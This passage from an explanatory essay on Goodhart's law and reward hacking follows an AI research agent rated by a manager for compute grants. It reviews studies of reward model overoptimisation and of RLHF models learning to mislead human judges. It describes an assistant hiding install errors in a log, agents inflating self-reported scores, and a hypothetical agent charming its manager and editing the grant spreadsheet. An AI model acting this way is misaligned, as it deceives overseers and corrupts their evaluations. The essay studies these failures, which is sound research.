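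It might also be too pessimistic for research, where a few results may be worth more than all the others combined. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation between ratings and real values among the top options approaches 1 if real values and errors both follow power laws and the errors have the thinner tail. The highest-rated proposal would then probably be a real breakthrough.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses the same words differently. It calls the effect weak when the expected real value stays below its maximum and strong when that value falls to its minimum. It adds a benign form for cases like the normal one, where the correlation among the top options fades to zero but the expected real value keeps rising. The manager can then trust the shortlist but should put little weight on the order within it.

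### Errors that depend on the work

As long as the error is independent of real value, choosing the highest-rated proposal cannot leave the company worse off in expectation than picking at random. For any given error, a better proposal is more likely to win than a worse one. If the winner is worse than average in expectation, the manager must make different errors about good work and bad work.

This can happen even with normal errors. If c is the covariance of V and E, the fraction k becomes (Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(E) + 2c). Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that real values vary more than errors do, which makes k always positive. When errors vary more, k can be negative. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 3 and a correlation of −0.5 with real value. The best-rated of 100 proposals then has a rating of about 6.6 and a real value of about −0.5. A manager could make errors like these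 even if no agent means to deceive, for example when a broken baseline tends to make savings look larger than any sound method could achieve.

The highest-rated work can disappoint even when the judge's errors average zero at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the judge makes errors only about options whose real value is within one standard deviation of the average. Those errors are large enough that very strong selection returns only these middling options, although far better ones are available. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of real value, but has a heavier tail for worse options. As selection becomes stronger, the expected real value of the chosen option falls without limit.

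Errors with lighter tails aren't always safer when the errors depend on the work being judged. In a case Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse, large errors occur mostly on low-value options. The expected real value falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail.

In a research gate, judging error seems likely to depend somewhat on the value of the work. Ambitious proposals probably vary more in value than routine ones and are harder to judge, so the most extreme errors will tend to involve them. But some of the best work is easy to judge, such as a proof that a computer can verify, and in those cases the dependence helps.

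### Are people's errors heavy-tailed?

The manager's errors can be very large even though the scores run only from 1 to 10, because the scale limits the scores but not the consequences. If a report scores 9 and the method it recommends ruins a $5 million training run, the error in terms of value is enormous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, in a passage they call speculative, that when a measure has no long upper tail but real value has a long lower one, the tail of the error is essentially the tail of possible harm. If so, the manager's errors are as heavy-tailed as the damage that plausible reports can do.

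The direct tests used learned reward models, AI models that score text as a human rater might. Kwa and colleagues scored thousands of random strings with two open models, and 16,000 passages from a chatbot with one of the two, Starling 7B-alpha. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, although Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that Starling would overrate. The best one they found scored about 2.2, against an average of 0.3 for ordinary text, but the chatbot would essentially never write it. These results suggest light tails, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and the tests measured the spread of the scores, not of their errors.

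There is much less evidence about errors in human judgment. The seven claims of at least a tenfold gain in METR's survey are consistent with occasional very large errors, but seven answers are too few to establish the shape of the error distribution's tail.

To get better evidence, the company would need to find out the real value of many proposals, including a random sample funded regardless of rating and many of the top-rated ones. It could then plot average real value against rating. If the errors are independent and normal, the points should lie close to a straight line. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the line should bend and eventually turn down. This plot is more useful than an estimate of the tail's shape, because the company needs to know whether its own gate selects strongly enough to reach the bend.

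Small audits will usually miss the errors that matter. If the manager wildly overrates one proposal in 1,000, an audit of 100 random proposals has a 90 percent chance of finding none of these errors. But a pool of 1,000 proposals has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one, and if it does, a gate that picks the highest-rated proposal will probably fund it. Comparing the scores of several managers takes less work than an audit, but it misses any error they share.

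### Overoptimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, reports the best-known measurements of how selection affects a learned judge. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They treated the scores of this "gold model" as the truth. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of those comparisons to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers for a proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

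They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite, much as the manager picks from 100 proposals. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model itself. For both methods, Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimised answers had moved from the original ones by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 for n = 100 and 10 for n = 60,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, and a starting score of zero, these curves fitted the gold score R:

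- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Under both formulas, the gold score rises, peaks and falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under the other formula, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, before testing it up to 60,000, and it held.

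Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Fresh labels help in theory. If researchers divide the optimisation into k equal stages and retrain the proxy for each, the reinforcement-learning formula gains a term βd log k, assuming the constants stay the same across stages.

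Independent normal error cannot explain why the gold score falls after its peak, because with such error the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects, in which optimised answers move outside the range the proxy was trained on. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is error that depends on real value, since the reward models they tested appeared light-tailed. They allow that OpenAI's models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. The two explanations are compatible, since a proxy that is inaccurate on unfamiliar answers may be least accurate on the bad ones.

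### What later experiments changed

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites work from 2024 that found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. It also cites several papers in which combining reward models reduced the damage.

Aouad and colleagues ran their own experiment to test how the height of the peak depends on the amount of feedback. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They then selected the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. The highest gain in gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although for the smallest proxies a plain logarithm fitted about equally well.

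The gain grows extremely slowly with more comparisons. Aouad and colleagues prove that, when real values are normally distributed, it cannot exceed σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}). Here σ is the standard deviation of real value, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a question. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about 40 percent. Aouad and colleagues compare the process to picking from a series of normal random draws using noisy comparisons, which is close to the manager's position with 100 proposals. A company that uses a model of the manager's taste to choose among drafts should therefore match the number of drafts to the number of past judgments it has. Only a year of monthly scores gives it very little basis for strong selection.

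Other recent work questions whether judges should be chosen for their accuracy on ordinary cases. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained two kinds of AI judge for creative writing, one that reasoned before answering and one that answered immediately. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold model, but when the judges were used to train language models, the immediate ones produced the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons. The researchers trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the reasoning may not be the cause. The ranking also depends on the gold model that did the final scoring, and a small follow-up with a different gold model was inconclusive.

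Researchers don't need a gold model when the correct answer is known. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports reinforcement learning against AI judges on school mathematics problems. The judges had no special training for the task and were easy to exploit. The successful exploits were ordinary wrong solutions, with no tricks aimed at the judge. The test is narrow, but it supports the view that pressure towards a high rating is enough to produce bad work that passes.

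None of these experiments optimised against a human judge, and Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences to future work. Unlike a manager, a gold model doesn't get tired, and it applies the same standard to the ten-thousandth answer as to the first. By then a manager may have become careless, or may have noticed that all the reports have started to look alike and become suspicious. The proxies and the gold model of 2022 also came from the same family of language models and may have shared blind spots, in which case the measured gap was too small. Most importantly, the gold score is correct by definition, so the curves show how far a proxy departs from the judge but leave out the judge's own mistakes. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, since human raters sometimes choose answers that only appear to give them what they want.

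## Work that looks more valuable than it is

An agent that learns or predicts what its manager rewards can raise its rating without relying on lucky misjudgments. It can do better work or make the work look better, and it will tend towards whichever takes fewer GPU-hours.

Organisations had this problem with human workers first. In *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), the management scholar Steven Kerr collected cases such as universities that hope for good teaching but reward publications. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) modelled a worker with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Strong rewards for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the rest, so an employer may do better with weak incentives or a flat wage. George Baker (1992) studied what makes a performance measure a good basis for pay. In his model, the actions that raise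 the measure should also raise the value of the work, and this matters more than whether the two usually move together.

### Splitting effort between substance and presentation

Suppose the research agent can put effort w into substance, such as stronger baselines and repeated runs, and effort p into presentation, such as trying extra settings until one produces a striking chart. Both have diminishing returns, so w units of substance cost w² GPU-hours and p units of presentation cost p². An agent with R² GPU-hours then faces the limit

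w² + p² = R²

The manager gives presentation twice the weight of substance:

J = w + 2p

One more GPU-hour raises J by 1/(2w) if the agent uses it for substance and by 1/p if it uses it for presentation. The best split makes these gains equal, so p = 2w. Substituting this into the limit on GPU-hours gives 5w² = R², so w is about 0.45R, p is about 0.89R, and presentation takes four-fifths of the hours.

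The company's loss depends on how presentation affects real value. If it has no effect, V = w. If striking charts lead engineers to adopt methods that don't work, presentation lowers real value, and V might be w − 0.6p.

| | 10,000 GPU-hours (R = 100) | 40,000 GPU-hours (R = 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Judged value, J | 224 | 447 |
| Real value if presentation is harmless | 45 | 89 |
| Real value if presentation does harm | −9 | −18 |
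| Real value if all effort went into substance | 100 | 200 |

When presentation is harmless, the company gets less than half of the value it could have had, but a larger grant still produces more value. Many companies would accept that. A larger grant produces more harm if the presentation is harmful, yet the manager sees J double in both cases.

If the manager gives presentation a weight of b, and each unit of it does harm h, then V = R(1 − bh)/√(1 + b²). V is negative whenever bh is greater than 1, so with b = 2 it is negative once h exceeds 0.5. The gate can do some good even if good charts still influence the manager. With h = 0.6 and 10,000 hours, reducing the weight from 2 to 1.5 would raise V from −9 to about 6, and reducing it to 1 would raise V to 28.

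This problem may be hard to see in past reports. Suppose earlier authors did not tailor their reports to the manager. Suppose also that substance and presentation varied equally among those authors and had a correlation of 0.8, because careful researchers often write clearly. Then J and V have a correlation of about 0.5 in the old reports, even if presentation does harm. The agent breaks this correlation by choosing a mixture of substance and presentation that those authors rarely produced. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the same risk in reinforcement learning, where optimising a proxy can destroy its correlation with the true reward and produce worse results than the original policy.

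An audit can also be too reassuring. When presentation is harmless, J and V are both proportional to R, so a company that compared agents with different budgets would find a perfect correlation between ratings and outcomes. It would have no reason to suspect that more than half the possible value was missing.

The model also reproduces Holmström and Milgrom's case for weak incentives, provided the agent has some other reason to do careful work. Suppose the agent gives substance a weight of 1 for its own sake and gives J a weight of s. Its best ratio of presentation to substance is 2s/(1 + s). At s = 0.1, it chooses w = 0.98R, close to the maximum, and at s = 1 it chooses w = 0.71R. Weakening the incentive changes nothing for an agent that cares only about J, because it still spends whatever hours it has on the mixture that scores best.

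### Features that the judge leaves out

The company's loss was limited when presentation was harmless, because some substance always remained. Leaving a feature out of the judgment altogether can do much more damage. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020) showed that, under suitable assumptions, optimising a proxy that depends on only some of the features that matter can make the true reward arbitrarily low. According to *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), the result applies where features have diminishing marginal value and increasing opportunity costs.

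In a small example of this danger, the agent divides 9,000 GPU-hours among improving a new training method's speed, ease of use and reliability in rare cases. Real value is the sum of the natural logarithms of the three amounts, in thousands of hours. The manager judges speed and ease of use but never sees the rare cases, so J contains only those two logarithms. In each row of the table, the agent splits the hours not spent on reliability equally between speed and ease of use.

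| Hours spent on reliability | Judged value | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2.20 | 3.30 |
| 100 | 2.99 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 3.01 | −3.90 |

Moving the last 99 hours away from reliability raises the rating J by only 0.02 but lowers the value V by 4.6, which is most of the total loss. An agent that stopped at 99 percent of the best possible rating would do far less harm than one that kept going.

Skalse and colleagues asked a more general question, namely when optimising a proxy could make things worse at all. They compare policies, meaning rules for what an agent does in each situation. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Writing V and J for the average true reward and the average proxy reward, this means there are policies π and π′ with

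V(π) < V(π′) and J(π) > J(π′)

Switching from π′ to π then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's ranking of two sets of rooms. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, and the owner gets one clean room instead of two. A proxy can also give every room 1 point without reversing the ranking when the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. If the true values are 1, 1.5 and 3, the same proxy wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone, worth 3.

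These cases are safe only if the robot must either always clean a room or never clean it. Suppose it can also choose at random whether to clean, and the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. Cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen scores 0 but is worth 1, so the owner prefers it even though it scores lower on the proxy.

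Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If an agent can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two is constant. The proof relies on expected reward being linear in how often the agent takes each action in each situation. If two non-constant linear functions don't rise in the same direction, some change raises one and lowers the other. In the effort model, moving one unit from substance to presentation raises J by 1 and lowers V by at least 1. The same result holds when only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy are considered.

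Limiting the agent to a finite list of policies helps. If at least two of them behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. A manager who has the agent choose from five approved experimental protocols may therefore be safer than one who lets it design its own. But the theorem guarantees only that an unhackable proxy exists, and the manager's judgment may not be one.

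Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if they disagree only about an excellent policy that the agent would never discover, or if the loss is trivial. Hackability also doesn't mean that hacking will happen. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues in which optimising deliberately flawed proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine test settings.

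A less demanding definition compares the result with what people had before. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it for a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the best policy for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. This seems closer to the decision a company faces. Suppose presentation is harmless and a gate leads the agent to choose w = 0.45R. The gate has made things worse if the agent used to choose w = 0.8R. It is an improvement if the agent used to waste most of its hours and chose w = 0.3R, even if the gate is hackable in the strict sense.

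### When the judge cannot see part of the work

A manager who overrates charts has all the information they need but weighs it wrongly. The company can correct this without new information about the work by showing the manager that striking charts haven't predicted useful results. The manager can then give charts less weight next month.

A manager who never learns about the failed runs is harder to help. If the report contains no trace of them, the manager can't account for them by weighing its contents differently. The manager has to guess what the report left out, and the agent's rating depends on that guess.

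Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this situation for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare samples of an AI's behaviour and training favours the kinds they prefer. In their model, the AI goes through a full history of events, h, but the human sees only some observations, o(h). The human considers which histories could have produced these observations, gives each a probability, and judges the work by its expected value:

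J(h) = Σ B(h′ | o(h)) · V(h′)

Here B(h′ | o(h)) is the probability the human gives to history h′ after seeing o(h), and the sum runs over all possible histories. Lang and colleagues assume that the human prefers the sample with the higher J more often, with some random error. If the same history always produces the same observations, RLHF with unlimited comparisons selects the policies with the highest average J. An AI following such a policy may produce value, or it may only produce observations from which the human infers value.

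They separate the human's errors by direction. The overestimation error of a history is J − V if the human rates it too highly, and zero otherwise. The underestimation error is V − J if the human rates it too low, and zero otherwise. Two definitions then compare a policy with a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation** means that the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher average J.
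- **Overjustification** means that the policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower average V.

Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Overjustification leaves the human better informed, but it can still make the work worse. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who meets their adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan, but spends the whole hour on details that make the work look thorough. The adviser learns more about that work, but the project suffers from the lost planning time.

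Their main theorem compares a policy that is optimal for the observed return, J, but not for the true return, V, with one that is optimal for V but not for J. They again assume that each history produces fixed observations. Compared with the policy that is optimal for V, the policy that is optimal for J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The theorem follows from a short calculation. For any policy, average J minus average V equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The policy that RLHF selects has a higher J and a lower V than the truly optimal policy, so this difference is larger. Its overestimation error must therefore be higher or its underestimation error lower. A higher overestimation error together with the higher J is deceptive inflation, and a lower underestimation error together with the lower V is overjustification.

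### A hidden error message

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an AI assistant installs a graphics driver and then decides whether to install CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics processors. The human sees only a log. The assistant can stop after installing the driver, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try to install it with a command that hides error messages.

Installing the driver is worth 1. Installing CUDA successfully adds 10, and failing subtracts 5. Hiding a failure subtracts a further 1 in this version, because the human dislikes it. Successes always appear in the log. If only the driver appears there, the assistant may have stopped after installing it, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error.

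Suppose CUDA has a 50 percent chance of installing, and the human thinks that a log with only the driver has a 50 percent chance of concealing a failure. Stopping after the driver is worth 1 and a concealed failure is worth −5, so the human judges any such log to be worth the average, −2. Attempting CUDA with normal logging yields 11 or −4, for an average of 3.5, which the human judges correctly. Attempting it with hidden errors yields 11 or −5, for a true average of 3, but the human judges the failures to be worth −2 because they leave the same ambiguous log. The average judged value is therefore 4.5, which is higher than the 3.5 for normal logging, so RLHF selects hiding errors.

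| What the assistant does after the driver | V, 50% success | J, 50% suspicion | V, 10% success | J, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Attempts CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Attempts CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

This is deceptive inflation, because hiding raises both J and the human's overestimation error, from 0 to 1.5. With these values, hiding maximizes J whenever the human's suspicion is below 5/6 (about 83 percent). Lang and colleagues trained simulated assistants on this task, and their behaviour changed exactly where the formula predicted.

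Making the human more suspicious can backfire, as the last two columns of the table show. When CUDA has only a 10 percent chance of installing, the assistant should stop after the driver. But a human with 90 percent suspicion penalises the quiet log so heavily that the assistant scores higher by visibly attempting an installation that will probably fail. This overjustification lowers real value by 3.5 compared with stopping.

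The research manager faces the same ambiguity when a report doesn't mention a replication, because the agent may have skipped it for a good reason or run it and left out a bad result. Trusting the agent gives it a reason to omit failures, but a very suspicious manager may get months of pointless replications because they are the only way to prove that nothing is missing.

Lang and colleagues show that in the unrealistic case where the human knows exactly which policy the AI follows and reasons perfectly, average J equals average V, even if the human observes nothing. So missing observations do harm only because the human's beliefs don't match the AI's behaviour. A manager who learned from honest reports what silence means will misread it once agents have learned to leave things out. The manager can correct this, but needs some evidence that the agents' behaviour has changed.

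Lang and colleagues also tried to correct the training for a known gap in what the human sees. In simulations where the learning algorithm knew the human's beliefs exactly, the correction found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had not. They attribute one of these successes to luck. The correction failed in the fourth case because a successful installation looks the same whether errors are hidden or shown, so the human's choices could not reveal how much the human disliked hidden errors. A company would rarely know its manager's beliefs exactly. The examples are also tiny and use formulas in place of real people.

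### Judges with three or ten minutes

In an early demonstration, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had real people judge the work of small language models, with about 7 billion parameters. They trained the models on two tasks where they could establish the correct answer independently. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem.

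The researchers recruited 35 people to judge the answers and ten students to judge the programs. Judges had three minutes per answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes per program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more when they judged correctly. For each task, the judges assessed output from the original and trained models on 250 questions, without knowing which model had produced it.

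Wen and colleagues trained the models on proxies for these judges' decisions. For question answering, they used two reward models, one that imitated people's judgments of answers and arguments for this task and a general one based on people's preferences among chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule after a pilot study in which judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

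Training made people approve more of the output, but the output was hardly more correct.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
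| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong, so a change in difficulty cannot explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, the judges of the trained model did worse than chance. A manager who approved grants based on such judgments would have released more compute for work that was no better.

The trained models defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but false. Their programs were harder to read, contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, and often passed the judges' tests while failing others. This resembles moving effort from substance to presentation, although nobody instructed the models to mislead. Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that had found deliberately planted flaws in another model almost perfectly,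 but it did no better than chance on these models.

The programming reward was a realistic imitation of the judges. Its correlation with their decisions was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one judge and another, while the correlation between their decisions and actual correctness was only 0.49. The programming result is still perhaps less surprising than it sounds, because the reward was for passing two easy tests and the judges relied on easy tests too. But for the question-answering task, the task-specific reward came from people who had no time limit, and judges' acceptance of wrong answers still rose by 24 points.

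The time limits matter more when human judgments decide an AI's access to resources. The judges had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). A manager with a day for each report might catch many of these errors, but one who had to review forty reports in an afternoon would not be much better off than the judges.

### RSI Arena

In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agents themselves did the research and received the human judgments. From late September to mid-October 2026, ten AI agents each tried to turn the same raw language model into a useful assistant. They chose the data, wrote the training code and decided which version to submit. Each had six days, 1,000 GPU-hours and $300 of credit for its own model calls.

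Visitors to a conference and a website then compared the assistants. A visitor usually wrote a question, saw answers from two unnamed models, and voted for one, a tie, or neither. The researchers removed unreliable votes, which left 1,291 from the first round. They also tested the models on 20 benchmarks and included NVIDIA's own assistant, built from the same raw model, for comparison.

People chose the longer answer in 72 percent of the votes with a clear winner. The researchers therefore calculated a style-adjusted rating, which corrects for length, lists, headings and bold text. On this scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of votes against an answer in the same style.

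Each agent then received the questions, answers and votes from the 213 to 276 comparisons involving its own model. It had three more days, 500 GPU-hours and $150 to improve the model. The new models went through the same benchmarks and a second round of voting, in which NVIDIA's assistant was again the reference point.

Eight of the ten agents improved their model's style-adjusted rating relative to NVIDIA's assistant, with a median gain of 28 points across all ten. But on the 12 benchmarks the researchers used to measure progress, the median agent closed only another 2 percent of the gap between the raw model and NVIDIA's. The table gives five of the ten results. Its last column shows scores on StrongREJECT, which measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, so a lower score is safer.

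| Agent that trained the model | Change in rating | Change in benchmark progress | Median answer length, in tokens | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +172 | +4 | 61 → 508 | 12.2 → 1.2 |
| Step 5 Preview | +98 | +1 | 326 → 322 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | +68 | −18 | 342 → 460 | 2.6 → 24.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +6 | +11 | 519 → 305 | 1.2 → 0.6 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | −14 | +4 | 335 → 322 | 1.2 → 0.3 |

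Across the ten models, changes in ratings and in benchmarks had a correlation of −0.19, which is not evidence that agents traded one for the other. Huang and colleagues estimate that, with only ten models, a correlation must be stronger than about ±0.65 to be distinguishable from chance. The rough 95 percent interval is −0.7 to 0.5, so the true link could still be fairly strong. The correlation between the ratings and benchmark progress themselves fell from 0.72 to 0.30 between the rounds, but that drop is also uncertain.

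The most striking improvement came from the model whose answers grew from 61 to 508 tokens. It had the lowest rating in the first round, when a fifth of its answers were shorter than 150 characters. Some of the added length was probably a real improvement, since a one-line answer often leaves out what the user needs. The model gained about 305 points relative to NVIDIA's assistant without the style adjustment and 172 with it. Those 172 points could still partly reflect features of appearance that the adjustment's four measures of style don't capture, so we can't tell from the votes how much of the gain was real value.

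The evidence from other agents is mixed. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes, and changed its instructions and training answers to produce longer responses. Another used a reward model to choose training prompts and versions of its model. By the agent's own measurement, that reward model predicted votes about as well as answer length alone. But agents also fixed incomplete answers, needless refusals and repetition. Step 5 Preview's model gained 98 points with no change in answer length, and GPT-6 Astra's kept its place with much shorter answers. In the second round's recorded actions, Huang and colleagues found no sign that agents had tried to persuade voters or manipulate the voting.

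MiniMax M3.1 Flash's model became much more compliant with harmful requests while its rating rose. This shows that a rating can go up while a model becomes less safe, but not that the pursuit of ratings was the cause. The agent trained on its model's own answers to public prompts rather than on its votes, although it could have consulted the votes when deciding what to do. The task didn't mention safety, and StrongREJECT scores improved for the models that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3 trained.

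When votes and benchmarks disagree, the fault can lie in either, because benchmarks are also proxies. Much of the 18-point fall in MiniMax's benchmark progress came from answers in the wrong format. On one science test, 1,435 of its 1,584 answers lacked the final line that the scoring program looks for, compared with 80 in the first round. A human reader might not have minded the missing line.

Every agent received the same second-round allowance however people had voted, so the votes did not control access to resources. The instructions did promise agents a higher bonus for better results in the organisers' evaluation. More compute might not have been much of an incentive, since the agents left over 40 percent of their second-round GPU-hours unused. Each agent ran only once and received extra time along with the votes, so Huang and colleagues do not attribute the gains to human feedback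 alone.

If the organisers had used the second-round results to allocate the next grant, the outcome would have depended heavily on the rule they chose. Ranking by improvement in the style-adjusted rating would have put GPT-6 Astra eighth of ten, although its model had the largest benchmark gain. Ranking by the rating itself would have put it first, but without the style adjustment, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would have ranked first instead.

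The agents' own reports would have been a poor basis for any of these grants. Each agent wrote a description of its model, much as the research agent does every month. Gemini 3.8 Flash reported that its model scored 98.89 out of 100 on 128 test items that the agent had put together itself. On the organisers' benchmarks, the same model closed a median of 41 percent of the gap to NVIDIA's assistant.

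## Winning over the overseer instead of improving the work

The recorded actions in RSI Arena contain no sign that agents tried to persuade the voters. The research agent has more opportunity for persuasion because it deals with the same manager every month. It can send friendly messages, agree with the manager's theories or argue for a bigger budget, and any of these may raise its score without improving the research.

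### Where the incentive appears

A causal influence diagram is a drawing in which arrows show what affects what. It marks an agent's decision and its utility, the quantity the agent tries to maximise. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to work out which variables an agent could gain from controlling. For the research agent, the decision is how to spend the month and the utility is next month's GPU-hours. The diagram has three chains of arrows:

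- decision → experiments → report → judged value (J) → GPU-hours
- decision → messages → manager's opinion of the agent → judged value (J) → GPU-hours
- decision → experiments → real value (V)

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can change its expected utility by influencing that variable alone. To test whether the agent has this incentive on the manager's opinion, suppose the report stays the same and only the opinion changes, as it would after a month of friendly messages. If the manager then gives the report an 8 instead of a 7, and each point is worth 1,000 GPU-hours, the agent has gained 1,000 GPU-hours from the messages.

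Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. The manager's opinion lies on such a chain, and so do the experiments and the report, which is why a gate can also encourage good research. V is not on such a chain, because the manager sets the grant before anyone has used the results. An agent that wants only GPU-hours has no reason to care about V itself unless a later check connects V to a grant.

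The diagram shows which incentives are possible but not how strong they are. It looks the same whether the manager's opinion changes the score by three points or by a hundredth of a point.

*Agent Incentives* also shows how a redesign can remove an incentive. A system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks may gain from making its users more emotional, if that makes their clicks easier to predict. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the users' original preferences. Changing a user's opinions would then earn the system nothing. In the same way, the company could train a model on the manager's scores from before the agent arrived and grant hours according to its predictions. But that model would be a learned proxy, and the agent could exploit its errors. The predictions would also not reflect any good reasons the agent had given the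 manager to change their mind.

### A biased judge, a changed judge and a false record

A score can be too high because the manager has a fixed bias, because the agent has changed the manager, or because someone has altered the record. Suppose the March report deserves a 5. The manager likes reports that confirm a favourite theory, and would have given this one a 6 in January. After two months of pleasant contact with the agent, the manager gives it an 8. The agent then edits the spreadsheet that controls the grants, so the record shows a 9. The total error of 4 points has three parts:

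9 − 5 = (6 − 5) + (8 − 6) + (9 − 8)

The fixed bias accounts for 1 point, the change in the manager for 2 and the false record for 1. Each needs a different check. A colleague who does not share the theory could detect the fixed bias, and one who has never dealt with the agent could detect the change in the manager. To find the false record, the company has to compare the spreadsheet with the score the manager meant to give.

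*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treats several failures as one mathematical problem: a program misjudges an agent, an agent deceives or improperly influences its supervisor, or an agent hijacks the channel carrying the evaluation. In each case, a corruption function turns the true reward into a different observed reward, and the function can vary with the situation.

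"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that an agent cannot learn the true reward if there are no limits on how the reward it observes can be corrupted. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. Every world that fits the agent's observations has a mirror world that produces the same observations but in which each true reward r is replaced by 1 − r. An agent that does well in one must do badly in the other, so any agent's worst-case loss, compared with an agent that knows the true reward, is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

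By the same reasoning, a company that knows only the scores in its spreadsheet cannot tell excellent work from successful manipulation without some assumption about which scores are sound. For their positive results, Everitt and colleagues assume a limit on how many situations are corrupt and allow for some that the designers have made safe. A company could create similar safe cases by having an outsider score a few reports and keeping those scores where the agent cannot reach them.

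### Lobbying inside organisations

Economists have studied this problem among human employees. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, argues that when managers have discretion over decisions, the employees affected will waste time trying to sway them. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) call the resulting losses influence costs. These include the time spent lobbying, the bad decisions that result when lobbying works, and the losses from the organisation's measures to prevent it.

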